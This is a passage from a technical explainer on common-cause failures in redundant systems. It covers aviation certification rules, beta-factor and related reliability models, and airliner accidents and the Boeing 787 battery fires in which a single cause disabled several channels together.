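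The level of detail in the analysis affects which problems the engineers can find. If they treat all of a flight control computer's functions as one block, they cannot see whether an error that disables the normal control mode would also disable the switch to the backup mode. If they divide the control laws into individual filters and limiters, each piece may look too simple to be wrong, even though the danger lies in how the pieces interact.

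The authorities forbid manufacturers to assign numerical probabilities to development errors in these trees. They do not explain the ban, but there are good reasons for it.

Engineers estimate a failure rate by counting how often parts break over many hours of use. Identical parts generally break at different times. An error in a program is in every copy, and identical copies that receive the same inputs will meet the triggering conditions together. Suppose that an error stops a computer once in 100,000 hours. Multiplication would suggest that two copies stop in the same hour with a probability of

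10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

But if both copies receive the same inputs, the correct figure is 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred thousand times higher.

Even the 10⁻⁵ would be difficult to estimate in advance, because engineers would need to know what triggers the error and how often those conditions arise. If they knew that, they would normally correct the error. The FAA intends its probability figures only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. Lanzani and colleagues report that the industry does not assign probabilities to common modes because it is impractical to determine how likely they are.

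The same restriction applies to protective features. A manufacturer has to describe which errors a feature covers and which it does not, but the authorities do not want a percentage. A calculated figure of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition therefore contains no allowance for development errors.

### Monitors and what they share

A monitor can limit the effects of an error by detecting them and then switching channels, isolating a fault or starting a backup. The authorities warn that the error must not also affect the monitor or the response it triggers. The rejected flap design broke this rule because the check for unresponsive flaps ran on the same processor whose errors it was meant to detect.

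Another part of the same example has a better arrangement. Both lanes of the flap computer use identical chips to send the flap position to the main flight controls. A design error in the chip could make both lanes send the same wrong position, and comparing the lanes would not reveal it. But the data carry a checksum, a short code calculated from the data that no longer matches if the data change. The flight controls can therefore detect a value that the chip has altered, reject it and use a safe default. The authorities accept this without further protection because the error would have to get past a check outside the chip.

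An independent monitor can still miss an error if its threshold is too high, it reacts too slowly or it works only in some phases of flight. Manufacturers have to state these gaps for each monitor, and the authorities usually judge the monitors in a system together.

### When some exposure remains

The authorities liken development errors to particular risks, against which nobody expects perfect protection. On some aircraft, there is always a chance that a fragment from one engine could hit another. There may not be enough room to separate two systems fully, or moving a pipe away from one hazard may expose it to another. The authorities accept such designs if the manufacturer has taken all practical precautions and can justify the remaining risk.

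For development errors, the manufacturer has to identify every part of the design where one error could still be catastrophic, explain which further protections it considered, and say why they were impractical. Only then can it offer other evidence:

- **Service history** may help for a widely used component, such as the electronics for a standard data link. It is seldom enough for a whole system, and the earlier uses have to resemble the new one.
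- **Simplicity** counts only if tests and analysis can cover everything the component does. In the flap example, the authorities accept identical position sensors on the flap lever for this reason, with no protection against a shared design error.
- **Extra testing** can find more errors in a complex system, but it cannot replace error tolerance.
- **Action by the pilots** has limited value. Some flight control problems develop too quickly or too close to the ground, and it is hard to train a crew for an effect that nobody has predicted.

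The lever sensors are a reasonable exception because they are simple enough to test fully. The same argument would be much less convincing for a processor. The authorities also warn manufacturers against dividing a complex system into small pieces and calling each one simple.

The authorities acknowledge that these decisions are subjective, and they set no pass mark. They agreed on the rules, terms and method, but concluded that full agreement on which designs are acceptable would require overly prescriptive guidance, so two authorities could follow the same method and still disagree about the same aircraft. They left manufacturing errors, which some of them regard as a growing concern, for later work.

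## How do beta-factor models put a number on shared causes?

The aircraft checks end in a judgment that the channels are independent enough or that the design has to change. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s and tried to calculate the answer. They had borrowed fault trees from aerospace, where Bell Laboratories devised them in 1961 for the Minuteman missile's launch controls, and used them to estimate how often a reactor's redundant safety systems would fail.

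The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a NASA paper by Stott, Britton and colleagues, the study brought common-mode failure into risk analysis, but its figures for such failures needed improvement. In 1976, Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the validity of the procedure behind them "extremely weak".

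Karl Fleming had already described a simpler method in a 1974 report (some histories say 1975) for General Atomics, an American nuclear company. His method needs only one new quantity, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause shared with the other channels. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat count twenty models in the family that grew from Fleming's method.

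### The calculation

Take identical channels that each fail at a rate λ. Fleming divided the rate into a part for causes that affect only one channel and a part for causes that stop all of them at once:

- own causes: (1 − β)λ
- shared causes: βλ

Suppose there are m channels and any one of them is enough. The aircraft can lose the function because every channel fails from a cause of its own, or because one shared cause stops them all. For three channels, the fault tree becomes:

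```
Loss of the function  [OR]
├── Every channel fails from its own cause  [AND]
│   ├── Channel A fails     (1 − β)λt
│   ├── Channel B fails     (1 − β)λt
│   └── Channel C fails     (1 − β)λt
└── A shared cause stops every channel     βλt
```

For m channels on a flight of t hours, the probability of losing the function is approximately

P = ((1 − β)λt)^m + βλt

The exponent m appears only in the term for separate causes. These results are for the familiar channel, with λt = 10⁻⁴ on a one-hour flight, if one failure in a hundred has a shared cause (β = 0.01).

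| Channels | Multiplication alone (β = 0) | Separate causes | Shared cause | Total with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10⁻⁸ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three | 10⁻¹² | 9.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Four | 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is a thousand times the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ in every row. If the channels failed independently, adding the third would reduce the total by a factor of ten thousand, but with β = 0.01 it reduces it by about one per cent. Changing how the channels vote doesn't change the shared-cause term either. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives the same term for two channels of which one must work and three channels of which two must work.

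To reach 10⁻⁹ with these channels, the designer would need a β of about 10⁻⁵, meaning that only one failure in 100,000 had a shared cause. If β stayed at 0.01, each channel would have to be a thousand times more reliable, failing once in ten million hours.

### Beta as a correlation

Statisticians usually describe dependence with a correlation coefficient, ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always happen together. If two channels each fail with probability p, the definition of correlation gives

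P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two yes-or-no events each have probability p and their correlation is ρ, both occur with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The p² term is the probability if the events were independent, and the second term accounts for their correlation. The formula holds for any such pair, including misses by two AI safeguards. Setting it equal to the beta-factor result for two channels shows that ρ is almost exactly β when p is small. With p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.01, ρ is about 0.01.

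A correlation of 0.01, which researchers in most fields would dismiss as negligible, here raises the probability of losing both channels from 10⁻⁸ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of 101. This happens because the probability that channel B has failed, given that A has failed, rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0101. A given correlation raises the probability of a double failure by a larger factor when individual failures are rarer.

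In *An extension to the Alpha Factor method*, Torabi and Čepin varied the reliability of the parts in groups of two, three and four, using NRC parameters, and found that shared causes mattered more as the parts became more reliable. In the two-channel formula with β = 0.01, the shared cause contributes about 9 per cent of the total failure probability if each channel fails one time in ten, and 99 per cent if each fails one time in ten thousand.

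With three channels, the correlation between pairs no longer determines the probability that all three fail. Two designs can have the same pairwise correlation even if a shared cause always disables all three channels in one design and only ever two in the other.

### When a shared cause stops only some channels

Fleming's model assumes that a shared cause stops every channel, so it cannot represent one that stops only two of three. Govardhan Rao and colleagues conclude that the model gives reasonable results for two channels but is too pessimistic for more. Later models allow for partial failures but need more parameters.

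Torabi and Čepin write the probability of losing three parallel channels as

P = Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃

Q₁ is the probability that a particular channel fails alone, Q₂ that a shared cause stops a particular pair, and Q₃ that a shared cause stops all three. The middle term covers the three ways that a shared cause can stop one pair while the remaining channel fails separately.

Fleming and others developed the multiple Greek letter model in the 1980s. It keeps β as the probability that a channel's failure comes from a cause that also stops at least one other channel. It adds γ (gamma), the probability that such a cause also stops a third channel. Groups of more than three channels need more parameters. If each channel's failure probability p is 10⁻⁴, β is 0.01 and γ is 0.5, the probability Q₃ that a shared cause stops all three channels is βγp, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. This is half the value the simple beta-factor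 model gives.

A Norwegian method called PDS, which engineers use for offshore and railway safety systems, takes a similar approach, using ready-made correction factors based on expert judgment. For a function that needs only one working channel, Rausand and Lundteigen give factors that reduce the shared-cause term to 0.5 of its two-channel value with three channels, 0.3 with four and 0.15 with six. Extra channels now help, but even six would only bring the example down to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, still 150 times the limit.

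Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed the **alpha-factor model** in 1987. O'Connor and Mosleh define each alpha factor as the fraction of failure events that stop a given number of channels (*Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*). Suppose the records for groups of three channels contain 100 events, of which 97 stopped one channel, two stopped two and one stopped all three. The alpha factors are then 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01.

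An alpha factor is a fraction of failure events, whereas β is a fraction of channel failures, so an alpha factor of 0.01 for triple failures differs from β = 0.01. The 100 events contain 97 + 4 + 3 = 104 failed channels, three of them in the triple event. A failed channel therefore has a 2.9 per cent chance of having failed with both of the others. With p = 10⁻⁴, Q₃ is 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, so an analyst who mistook the alpha factor for β would underestimate Q₃ by a factor of nearly three.

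**Binomial failure rate model.** William Vesely derived this model in 1977 by assuming that shocks hit the whole group at random times. Each shock stops each channel with some probability, independently of the other channels. Rausand and Lundteigen work through an example with three channels that technicians test once a year. Each channel fails from its own causes at 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Shocks arrive at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and each stops any given channel with probability 0.2. All three channels fail in 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of shocks. The average probability that the function is unavailable is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, of which shocks account for 3.5 × 10⁻⁴.

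In the simple beta-factor model, every shock that stopped one of these channels would stop all three, so the shared-cause part would be about 8.8 × 10⁻³, 25 times higher. Which result is closer to the truth depends on the cause. Vibration may well break one unit and leave its neighbour working. For a software error in identical computers with the same inputs, the 0.2 becomes 1 and the extra channels again add no protection. The shock model still assumes that channels fail independently once a shock occurs, and analysts have to justify that assumption. They also struggle to estimate how often shocks occur, because nobody records the ones that break nothing.

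### Where the values come from

The best source is a record of real failures. The NRC keeps a database of common-cause failures, and an international exchange of such data began in 1994. The procedures for using these data grew out of work such as *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1988), which the NRC and the American electricity industry's research institute sponsored.

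Even with good records, someone has to decide whether two failures a few weeks apart had one cause, and Stott and colleagues describe that classification as partly a matter of judgment. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of gas detectors in a room that has become too humid. The humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, but the failures may happen far apart in time and look unrelated.

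Where records are missing, engineers estimate β by scoring the design. Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 yes-or-no questions. Twenty concern physical design, such as the separation and diversity of the channels. The others cover analysis, human factors and the environment. The total score gives a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the logic electronics, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

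Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that even designers find some of the checklist's questions ambiguous, that nobody has explained the scores, and that β may not change when a plant fixes one or two weaknesses.

An older scheme by R. A. Humphreys (1987) grades eight aspects of a system from a to e, adds the weights for those grades and divides by 50,000. β is 0.3 if every grade is the worst and 0.001 if every grade is the best. A design with the worst grade for separation and the best for everything else has a β of about 0.05, so one serious weakness is enough to keep β high.

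Another scheme from 1987 multiplies 19 scores between 0 and 1, where a lower score means a stronger defence, and it can have the opposite fault. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) consider a system with 18 almost worthless defences, scored 0.99 each, and one good defence, scored 0.1. The product is 0.083, so the one good defence makes a poorly defended system look adequately protected.

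The next table applies these values to channels with λt = 10⁻⁴ on a one-hour flight.

| Basis for β | β | Shared-cause term | Multiple of the 10⁻⁹ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to reach the limit | 0.00001 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Humphreys, best grades | 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| IEC 61508, decision electronics | 0.005 to 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 to 5,000 |
| IEC 61508, sensors and final elements | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
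| Humphreys, worst grades | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 30,000 |

The lowest β that either scheme allows, even for a design with the best grades, is at least a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁵ needed to meet the aviation target.

### Do the values transfer?

Anyone who takes β from a database assumes that the ratio of shared failures to all failures is about the same in the new system as in the systems the data came from. O'Connor and Mosleh list this assumption first among the limitations of such models. It is convenient because total failure rates are fairly easy to measure and shared failures are rare.

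The beta-factor model can mislead even within one system. Suppose a manufacturer fits better bearings to its pumps and halves their failure rate. An analyst who keeps β constant will also halve the calculated rate of shared failures, although better bearings don't prevent a fluid leak that could stop both pumps. Rausand also points out that analysts usually hold the total failure rate fixed, so when engineers remove a shared cause and β falls, oddly, the calculated rate of independent failures goes up.

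The beta-factor model is harder still to apply to dissimilar channels, because the original β describes identical ones. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that uses the geometric mean of the channels' failure rates, but they warn that it may be unrealistic unless the rates are similar.

Common-cause parameters estimated in one industry may not apply in another. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear industry had developed further in the meantime. NASA's Constellation programme, which was meant to take astronauts back to the Moon, required alpha factors calculated by an NRC method. The generic data came from nuclear plants, which differ from one another in design, maintenance and testing, and differ even more from rockets.

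Stott and colleagues found that the results depended on whether plants tested all the channels of a group together or staggered the tests. In the NRC's formulas, assuming staggered tests triples the count of opportunities for a three-channel failure, so the same records give a third of the probability. NASA's analysts could not agree on which assumption to use, and the programme let each part of the project choose the one that matched its test plans.

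Stott and colleagues call this improper, because the choice of formula should depend on how nuclear plants collected the data, not on how NASA would test a rocket. When analysts compared designs, an option with staggered tests looked safer partly because they had assumed it was. Staggering may bring real benefits, for instance if different people do each test, but these formulas do not represent them. Stott and colleagues recommended using the non-staggered formulas whatever the test schedule.

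### Extending the model to software

Databases of pump and valve failures are little help with software, in which every copy contains the same errors. Shorthill and colleagues adapted Humphreys' scoring to estimate β without failure data, and applied it to a reactor's automatic shutdown system. Its eight identical processors, spread across four divisions, compare sensor readings with set limits, and each division has its own sensors.

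The scoring gave β = 0.045 for the hardware and 0.429 for the software, where β is the fraction of failures that would stop all eight processors. Another 0.568 of the software failures would stop both processors in one division, leaving only about 0.003 confined to a single processor.

Those figures are plausible, but they are weak evidence. The researchers expected identical software to fail together, so they raised the upper limit of β to 0.999 and gave the heaviest weights to software diversity and input similarity. They report that the outcome matches their assumptions, as one would expect. The processors that vote on the shutdown signals run the same software on the same inputs, yet the method treats 43 per cent of their software failures as independent, which looks wrong.

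Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures*, extended this work at Idaho National Laboratory to systems with two different programs. They say their analyses demonstrate a method rather than evaluate a real control system, and that they had limited design information and test data. In IEC 61508, qualitative measures are the preferred way to avoid software failures, and aviation authorities similarly refuse to put probabilities on development errors.

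### Does aircraft certification use beta factors?

Aircraft fault trees normally do not include a β factor. Lanzani and colleagues report that the aviation industry assigns no probabilities to common modes, and Rausand and Lundteigen mention the aviation analyses only as ways to find and remove shared causes. A known shared cause, such as the power supply P that feeds three computers, does appear in the tree with its own probability. The tree has no entry for shared causes that nobody has identified, which β is meant to cover.

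One apparent exception is the claim by Govardhan Rao and colleagues that the aviation industry uses the unified partial method, which derives from Humphreys' scoring. They cite a conference paper about the power supply for lights as their reference for the method. That paper is weak support for a claim about a whole industry and has no evident bearing on certification.

The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures partly explains the absence. In the tree with a beta factor, the shared cause sits directly under the top OR gate and so forms a minimal cut set of one event. A manufacturer that entered a β as small as 10⁻⁶ would meet the numerical limit, but its tree would show a design that the rule forbids.

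Nuclear and space analysts instead use the number to estimate the total risk of a plant or mission and compare ways of reducing it, so finding that a shared cause dominates that risk is useful to them. Rausand describes the unified partial method as the standard approach in the British nuclear industry.

### A rough number or none?

The best argument for using a rough β is that multiplying the channels' failure probabilities without one assumes β = 0, the value with the least support. A β of 0.01 may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but it would still lead a designer to address whatever the first three channels have in common rather than add a fourth identical one.

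The first objection is the amount of evidence that certification would require. The imaginary fleet of a thousand aircraft flies 90 million hours, in which each channel would fail about 9,000 times. Even if none of those failures were shared, a statistician could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that β was below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. That limit is thirty times too high for the 10⁻⁹ target, and it could be calculated only after the fleet had retired.

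An estimate that nobody can check is also easy to skew. Govardhan Rao and colleagues observe that companies tend to begin with the IEC 61508 checklist and move to less conservative models once they have data, because a lower estimate means fewer safety requirements and lower costs. The change may be a legitimate correction, but companies have an incentive only to lower the estimate. At NASA, a modelling choice unintentionally biased comparisons between designs.

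Both arguments are sound because they concern different uses of β. A rough value is enough to check a design, since the shared cause dominates whether β is 0.1 or 0.001, and another identical channel will not help. But β cannot be used to prove that a failure is extremely improbable, because the required value is too small to measure and lower than any the scoring schemes can produce.

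## Which physical and maintenance causes have disabled redundant systems together?

In four airliner accidents between 1983 and 2008, a single cause disabled every channel of a redundant system, at least for a time. The causes were a burst engine, a bad repair, a maintenance mistake and ice in the fuel. All four aircraft types entered service before SAE published the first edition of its guide to zonal, particular risk and common mode analysis in 1996, so it is fairer to ask which analysis would lead an engineer to each weakness today.

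### United 232: three hydraulic systems and one engine

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board when the fan disk at the front of its tail engine broke apart. Within about a minute, the flight controls stopped responding. The gauges for all three hydraulic systems, which move the control surfaces, read zero.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) describes the aircraft's redundant hydraulics. Each of the three systems had its own fluid and drew power from a different engine. Two systems served each control surface, and any one was enough to fly and land. If an engine stopped, motor pumps could pass power between systems without mixing their fluid. If all the engine-driven pumps stopped, a generator could drop into the airstream and run an electric pump. The designers ran the pipes along different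 sides of the fuselage and through different parts of the tail.

These backups all restore pumping power but cannot replace lost fluid. The crew deployed the generator and switched on its pump, but the pump had no effect because the systems had drained.

Fragments of the DC-10's tail engine cut the pipes of hydraulic systems 1 and 3 in the right half of the tailplane. System 2 was vulnerable even without flying fragments because its engine-driven pumps sat on that engine, directly below the fan, and tore away when the fan broke up. The DC-10 therefore had only two hydraulic systems that could survive a violent failure of the tail engine.

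The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two wing engines, while an off-duty instructor worked the throttles. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the right wing struck the ground first and the aircraft broke up. The NTSB counted 111 deaths and 185 survivors. After DC-10 pilots flew the same failure in a simulator, the investigators concluded that a safe landing was virtually impossible and that no training would help.

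On 1 July 1970 Douglas, the manufacturer, told the FAA that the aircraft's engines and systems were well isolated, and that the probability of a failure in one harming the others was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this 16 days later. Today "extremely remote" corresponds to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less, but the FAA published its first circular on such probabilities only in 1982. The NTSB reports no figure supporting Douglas's claim. Douglas, the FAA and United all thought a total hydraulic loss too unlikely to need an emergency procedure.

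There was already evidence that fan disks could burst. In April 1970, ten weeks before Douglas's letter, a fan disk on a DC-8 ruptured during take-off in Rome and fire destroyed the aircraft. The cause was a "hard alpha" flaw, a brittle spot in the titanium, and the same kind of flaw started the crack in the United disk. According to industry figures in the NTSB report, about 200 engines on commercial aircraft threw fragments through their casings between 1976 and 1983, or roughly 25 a year. Disks failed in 52 of those events, 15 of which caused significant or severe damage to the aircraft.

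A particular risk analysis would start from this event and identify every pipe that fragments could reach. The NTSB thought that Douglas could have added protection if it had predicted the spread and energy of the debris. The FAA first published methods for such predictions in 1988, and even those assumed that a disk breaks into three pieces and only one hits the aircraft.

A smaller question is whether the inspections of the disk were independent. Inspectors examined it six times and passed it every time. The last inspection was 760 flights before the accident, when the crack was about half an inch long and should have been visible. All six inspections used fluorescent dye, and five took place in one workshop. That workshop hung the disk from a cable through its central hole, and the crack was growing on the surface of that hole. The NTSB considered the cable as one of several possible explanations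 for the final miss. If the workshop routinely hung disks this way, the cable could have hidden the crack more than once.

Douglas developed a valve that closes automatically when fluid in system 3 runs low, to keep the rest from draining out through broken pipes in the tail. The pilots would then keep some use of the ailerons and slats on the wings and could still trim the aircraft at half the normal rate. The FAA made the valve compulsory in 1990. It protects against a burst tail engine, but the NTSB noted that it gives no added protection if a wing engine bursts. A leak elsewhere in system 3 could also close the valve when the other two systems are working.

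The NTSB saw no inherent advantage in fitting more hydraulic systems than airliners already had, and asked for a backup with a different source of power. An industry task force had a broader assignment, to find other ways to control an aircraft after the total loss of redundant systems, "regardless of the probability of such loss".

### Why the 10⁻⁹ figure leaves out engine bursts

The FAA exempts uncontained rotor failure, in which pieces of a spinning engine part escape the casing, from its current probability rule, § 25.1309(b). This type of failure brought down United 232. The FAA also exempts ruptures of the engine case and fires that burn through it. Other rules cover these events, chiefly § 25.903(d)(1), which requires "design precautions" to minimise the hazard to the aircraft from a rotor failure. The engine must also meet separate standards.

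The FAA's circular doesn't explain the exemption, but the reason is probably that some aircraft could not meet a rule forbidding every catastrophic single failure. A burst disk is a single failure, and on some aircraft no layout makes it harmless. According to the NTSB, an industry working group accepted that there was no known way to contain some engine parts.

The exemption changes how to read a fault tree for the loss of all hydraulic power. A total of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour covers the causes that fall under § 25.1309(b), and nothing in the total represents a rotor burst. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a disk bursts through its casing once in ten million flight hours and that one burst in twenty cuts every hydraulic system:

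10⁻⁷ × 1/20 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The real chance of losing the function would then be six times the calculated one, even though the manufacturer had complied with both rules. The calculated figure is a limit for only one class of causes. Finding the probability of losing hydraulic power for any reason means adding the excluded causes separately, and § 25.903(d)(1) does not require that number.

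### Japan Airlines 123: four systems in one tail

Four years before the United accident, a Boeing 747 lost all four of its hydraulic systems. On 12 August 1985, Japan Airlines flight 123 was climbing out of Tokyo when its rear pressure bulkhead, the dome that separates the pressurised cabin from the tail, tore open. The aircraft had scraped its tail on landing seven years earlier, and Boeing's repair team had joined part of the bulkhead with one effective row of rivets where the repair needed two. The joint weakened with each flight until it failed.

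Cabin air rushed into the tail, blew off most of the fin and broke the pipes of all four systems. The crew tried to steer with the engines, as the United crew later did, and kept the aircraft in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board.

The four systems had separate pumps and fluid, but all of them supplied the rudder and so ran pipes into the fin. A zonal analysis would have shown four sets of pipes in one compartment, and a particular risk analysis of sudden decompression would have examined what the escaping air would do there. *Common Cause Failures* (2008), course notes by the consultancy R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, describes an earlier decompression accident, in which a badly latched cargo door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris in 1974. The loss of pressure broke the cabin floor and damaged the tail controls, and all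 346 people on board died.

The NTSB's review of the accident gives no probability for the loss of all four systems. Boeing later covered the opening through which air could reach the fin and fitted a device to preserve the fluid in one system. Douglas subsequently made a change similar to the second one. Both were designed to preserve the part of the system ahead of the damage if pipes in the tail broke.

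In its United 232 report the NTSB listed the earlier cases in which large airliners had lost hydraulic flight controls. With United 232 added, they are:

| Date | Aircraft | Shared cause | Systems lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1971 | Boeing 747, San Francisco | Struck a lighting structure on take-off after the crew used the wrong speeds | 3 of 4 | Landed safely |
| September 1981 | Lockheed L-1011, New Jersey | Fan assembly escaped from the tail engine | 3 of 4 | Landed safely |
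| August 1985 | Boeing 747, Japan | Decompression through a faulty repair | 4 of 4 | Crashed |
| July 1989 | Douglas DC-10, Iowa | Fan disk burst in the tail engine | 3 of 3 | Crashed |

Two of the three aircraft with four systems landed with only one still working, and everyone on board survived. The simplest beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always stops every channel, so it would predict almost no benefit from a fourth system. But physical damage often disables only some channels, so an extra one can help if its pipes follow a different route. This is some reason to qualify the NTSB's doubts about extra systems, though four cases are too few to settle the question.

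### Eastern 855: the same omission on three engines

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines flight 855, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011 that had left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board, was nearly lost for reasons unrelated to damage. The NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces the cause to the night before.

Each engine had a chip detector, a magnetic probe in the oil line that collects metal particles, an early sign of wear. Mechanics removed and replaced the probes about every 22 flight hours. Two rubber O-rings seal each probe. A probe installed without them opens a valve in the oil line and lets the oil escape. Leaving the probe out altogether would have been safer, because the valve then stays shut and the engine leaks only slowly.

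Mechanics normally took the detectors from a cabinet in the foreman's office, with the seals already fitted. That night the cabinet was empty, so one mechanic drew three from the stock room. They came in sealed packages tagged as serviceable, but none had seals. He fitted two, working by feel, and gave the third to a colleague, who fitted it to the tail engine. Both relied on the tags. They then turned each engine over for about ten seconds, saw no oil and signed off the work.

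The low-pressure warning for the tail engine came on during the descent to Nassau. The captain shut the engine down and turned back to Miami. Then the warnings for the other two engines came on, and all three oil gauges read zero. The crew decided that the gauges must be wrong. According to the NTSB's account, the captain put the chance of all three engines running out of oil at "one in millions". He had treated the three failures as independent, as a fault tree does at an AND gate. His conclusion was sensible given that assumption, but the assumption was false.

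Both remaining engines failed five minutes apart. The aircraft then glided for five minutes, from about 12,000 feet to 4,000, while the cabin crew prepared the passengers for a landing in the sea. The pilots had shut down the tail engine before it ran out of oil. They restarted it on the third attempt and landed using only that engine. Nobody was hurt.

Eastern's records allow a rough check of the multiplication. The airline estimated that it had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981. It had recorded 12 earlier incidents of missing detectors or bad seals, 11 of them in that period, and none had affected more than one engine. That is about one fault in 10,000 changes, so three faults on one aircraft should occur with a probability of

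10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹² per visit.

With three engines per aircraft, 100,000 changes make about 33,000 visits. Multiplying the single-engine fault rates predicts 0.00000003 triple faults in that many visits, and there was one. Unreported faults might make the true single-engine rate higher, but ten times as many faults would still give a triple-fault probability of only 10⁻⁹ per visit. Counting the accident, 3 of the 15 known faults had a shared cause, which would be a β of 0.2. This estimate is crude because it rests on one event, but it is well above the range that the IEC 61508 checklist allows.

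The common mode analysis is the natural place to catch this, because the FAA lists maintenance errors among the causes and all three engines received the same task on the same night. Zonal analysis also covers mechanics' mistakes, but only in one area of the aircraft at a time, and these engines were far apart. Having two mechanics do the work gave little protection, because both drew on the same stock and believed the same thing about the tags. Cherry & Associates describe a similar case on a test flight. Someone had wrongly adjusted the slat switches in both channels of a stall recovery system, and the system operated just after take-off.

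The airline and the FAA had known of the earlier incidents. After the first few, in late 1981, the FAA told Eastern to change its written instructions, which it did that December. Eight more incidents followed, and each time the FAA blamed the individual mechanic rather than the procedure. Its inspector for Eastern did not regard the problem as systemic. Eastern's written instructions were stricter than those of three other airlines because they required new seals at every change, but the night foreman knew of no mechanic who routinely fitted them. Within two weeks of the accident, the airline packed the seals separately, so that their absence would be obvious, and told mechanics to turn the engines over for at least 30 seconds. These changes make the mistake easier to notice but do not separate the work on one engine from the work on the others.

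### British Airways 38: ice in both fuel feeds

On 17 January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 from Beijing was about two miles from Heathrow when both engines lost power within seconds of each other and stopped responding to demands for more thrust. The aircraft came down on grass short of the runway, and everyone survived.

Each engine had its own fuel tank, pumps and pipes, and its own heat exchanger, which uses hot engine oil to warm the fuel. British investigators concluded that ice had probably built up inside the pipes during the long, cold cruise, when the engines used little fuel. When fuel flow increased on the approach, the ice came loose and blocked the face of each heat exchanger. The two fuel systems shared no equipment, but they had carried the same fuel at the same temperature for ten hours. Their heat exchangers were identical, and the autothrottle commanded more power from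 both engines at once.

The investigators found that the certification requirements did not account for ice that accumulates and then breaks loose, because nobody had recognised the danger and so nobody had assigned it a probability. Unlike the United 232 accident, the loss of both engines through ice falls under the 10⁻⁹ limit, because the fuel system is part of the powerplant installation, to which the FAA says § 25.1309 applies.

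A common mode analysis could have recorded that identical heat exchangers received equally cold fuel, but it was unlikely to have described how ice could block them. An engineer who listed ice as a possible cause might have ruled it out after reading the existing icing tests. Later in 2008, another 777 with the same type of engine lost thrust in only one engine and recovered. Rolls-Royce redesigned the face of the exchanger so that ice could not block it in the same way, and airlines used special procedures for cold fuel until the new part was available.

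All the engines had the same weakness on every flight, but two would fail together only under a particular combination of temperature, fuel flow and timing. Because that combination had not occurred in millions of flight hours on the type, the two fuel feeds had appeared to be independent.

### The Boeing 787 batteries: a cascade

In a cascade one element fails first and its failure brings down the next. Cherry & Associates write the probability of losing two channels in this way as

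λ₁ × λ₂ × m × t²,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the failure rates, t is the length of the flight and m is the factor by which the first failure raises the failure rate of the survivor. Two generators that share a load are an example, because the second has to work harder when the first stops. With m = 1 the formula is ordinary multiplication.

Each lithium-ion battery in the Boeing 787 has eight cells, and if one overheats badly enough, it can heat its neighbours until they fail as well. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, and failure had not spread between cells in its certification tests. Two batteries failed in January 2013, before the whole fleet had flown 100,000 hours. One burned on a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston, and nine days later another failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing in Japan.

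| | Smoke from a battery, per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Boeing's prediction | Less than 10⁻⁷ |
| Observed | At least 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The observed rate was at least 200 times the predicted rate. At the predicted rate, the chance of two or more events in 100,000 hours would be about one in 20,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. American investigators found that the Boston fire started with a short circuit inside one cell and spread to the others.

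The battery needed all of its cells, so this was not a loss of redundancy like the other four cases, but the reasoning went wrong at a similar step. Engineers can measure how often a single cell fails, but the danger depends on what happens to the next cell when one does. Tests had suggested that a failing cell would affect its neighbours only slightly, but in service it was almost certain to destroy them. Zonal analysis comes closest of the three independence analyses to covering this, provided that engineers apply it inside the battery case as well as around it.

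The FAA grounded the 787 in the United States, and other regulators followed. Boeing could not rule out another short circuit, so it redesigned the battery to limit the damage from one as well as to make one less likely. The new battery has better insulation between cells, a sealed steel enclosure and a vent to the outside.

### How often do shared causes strike?

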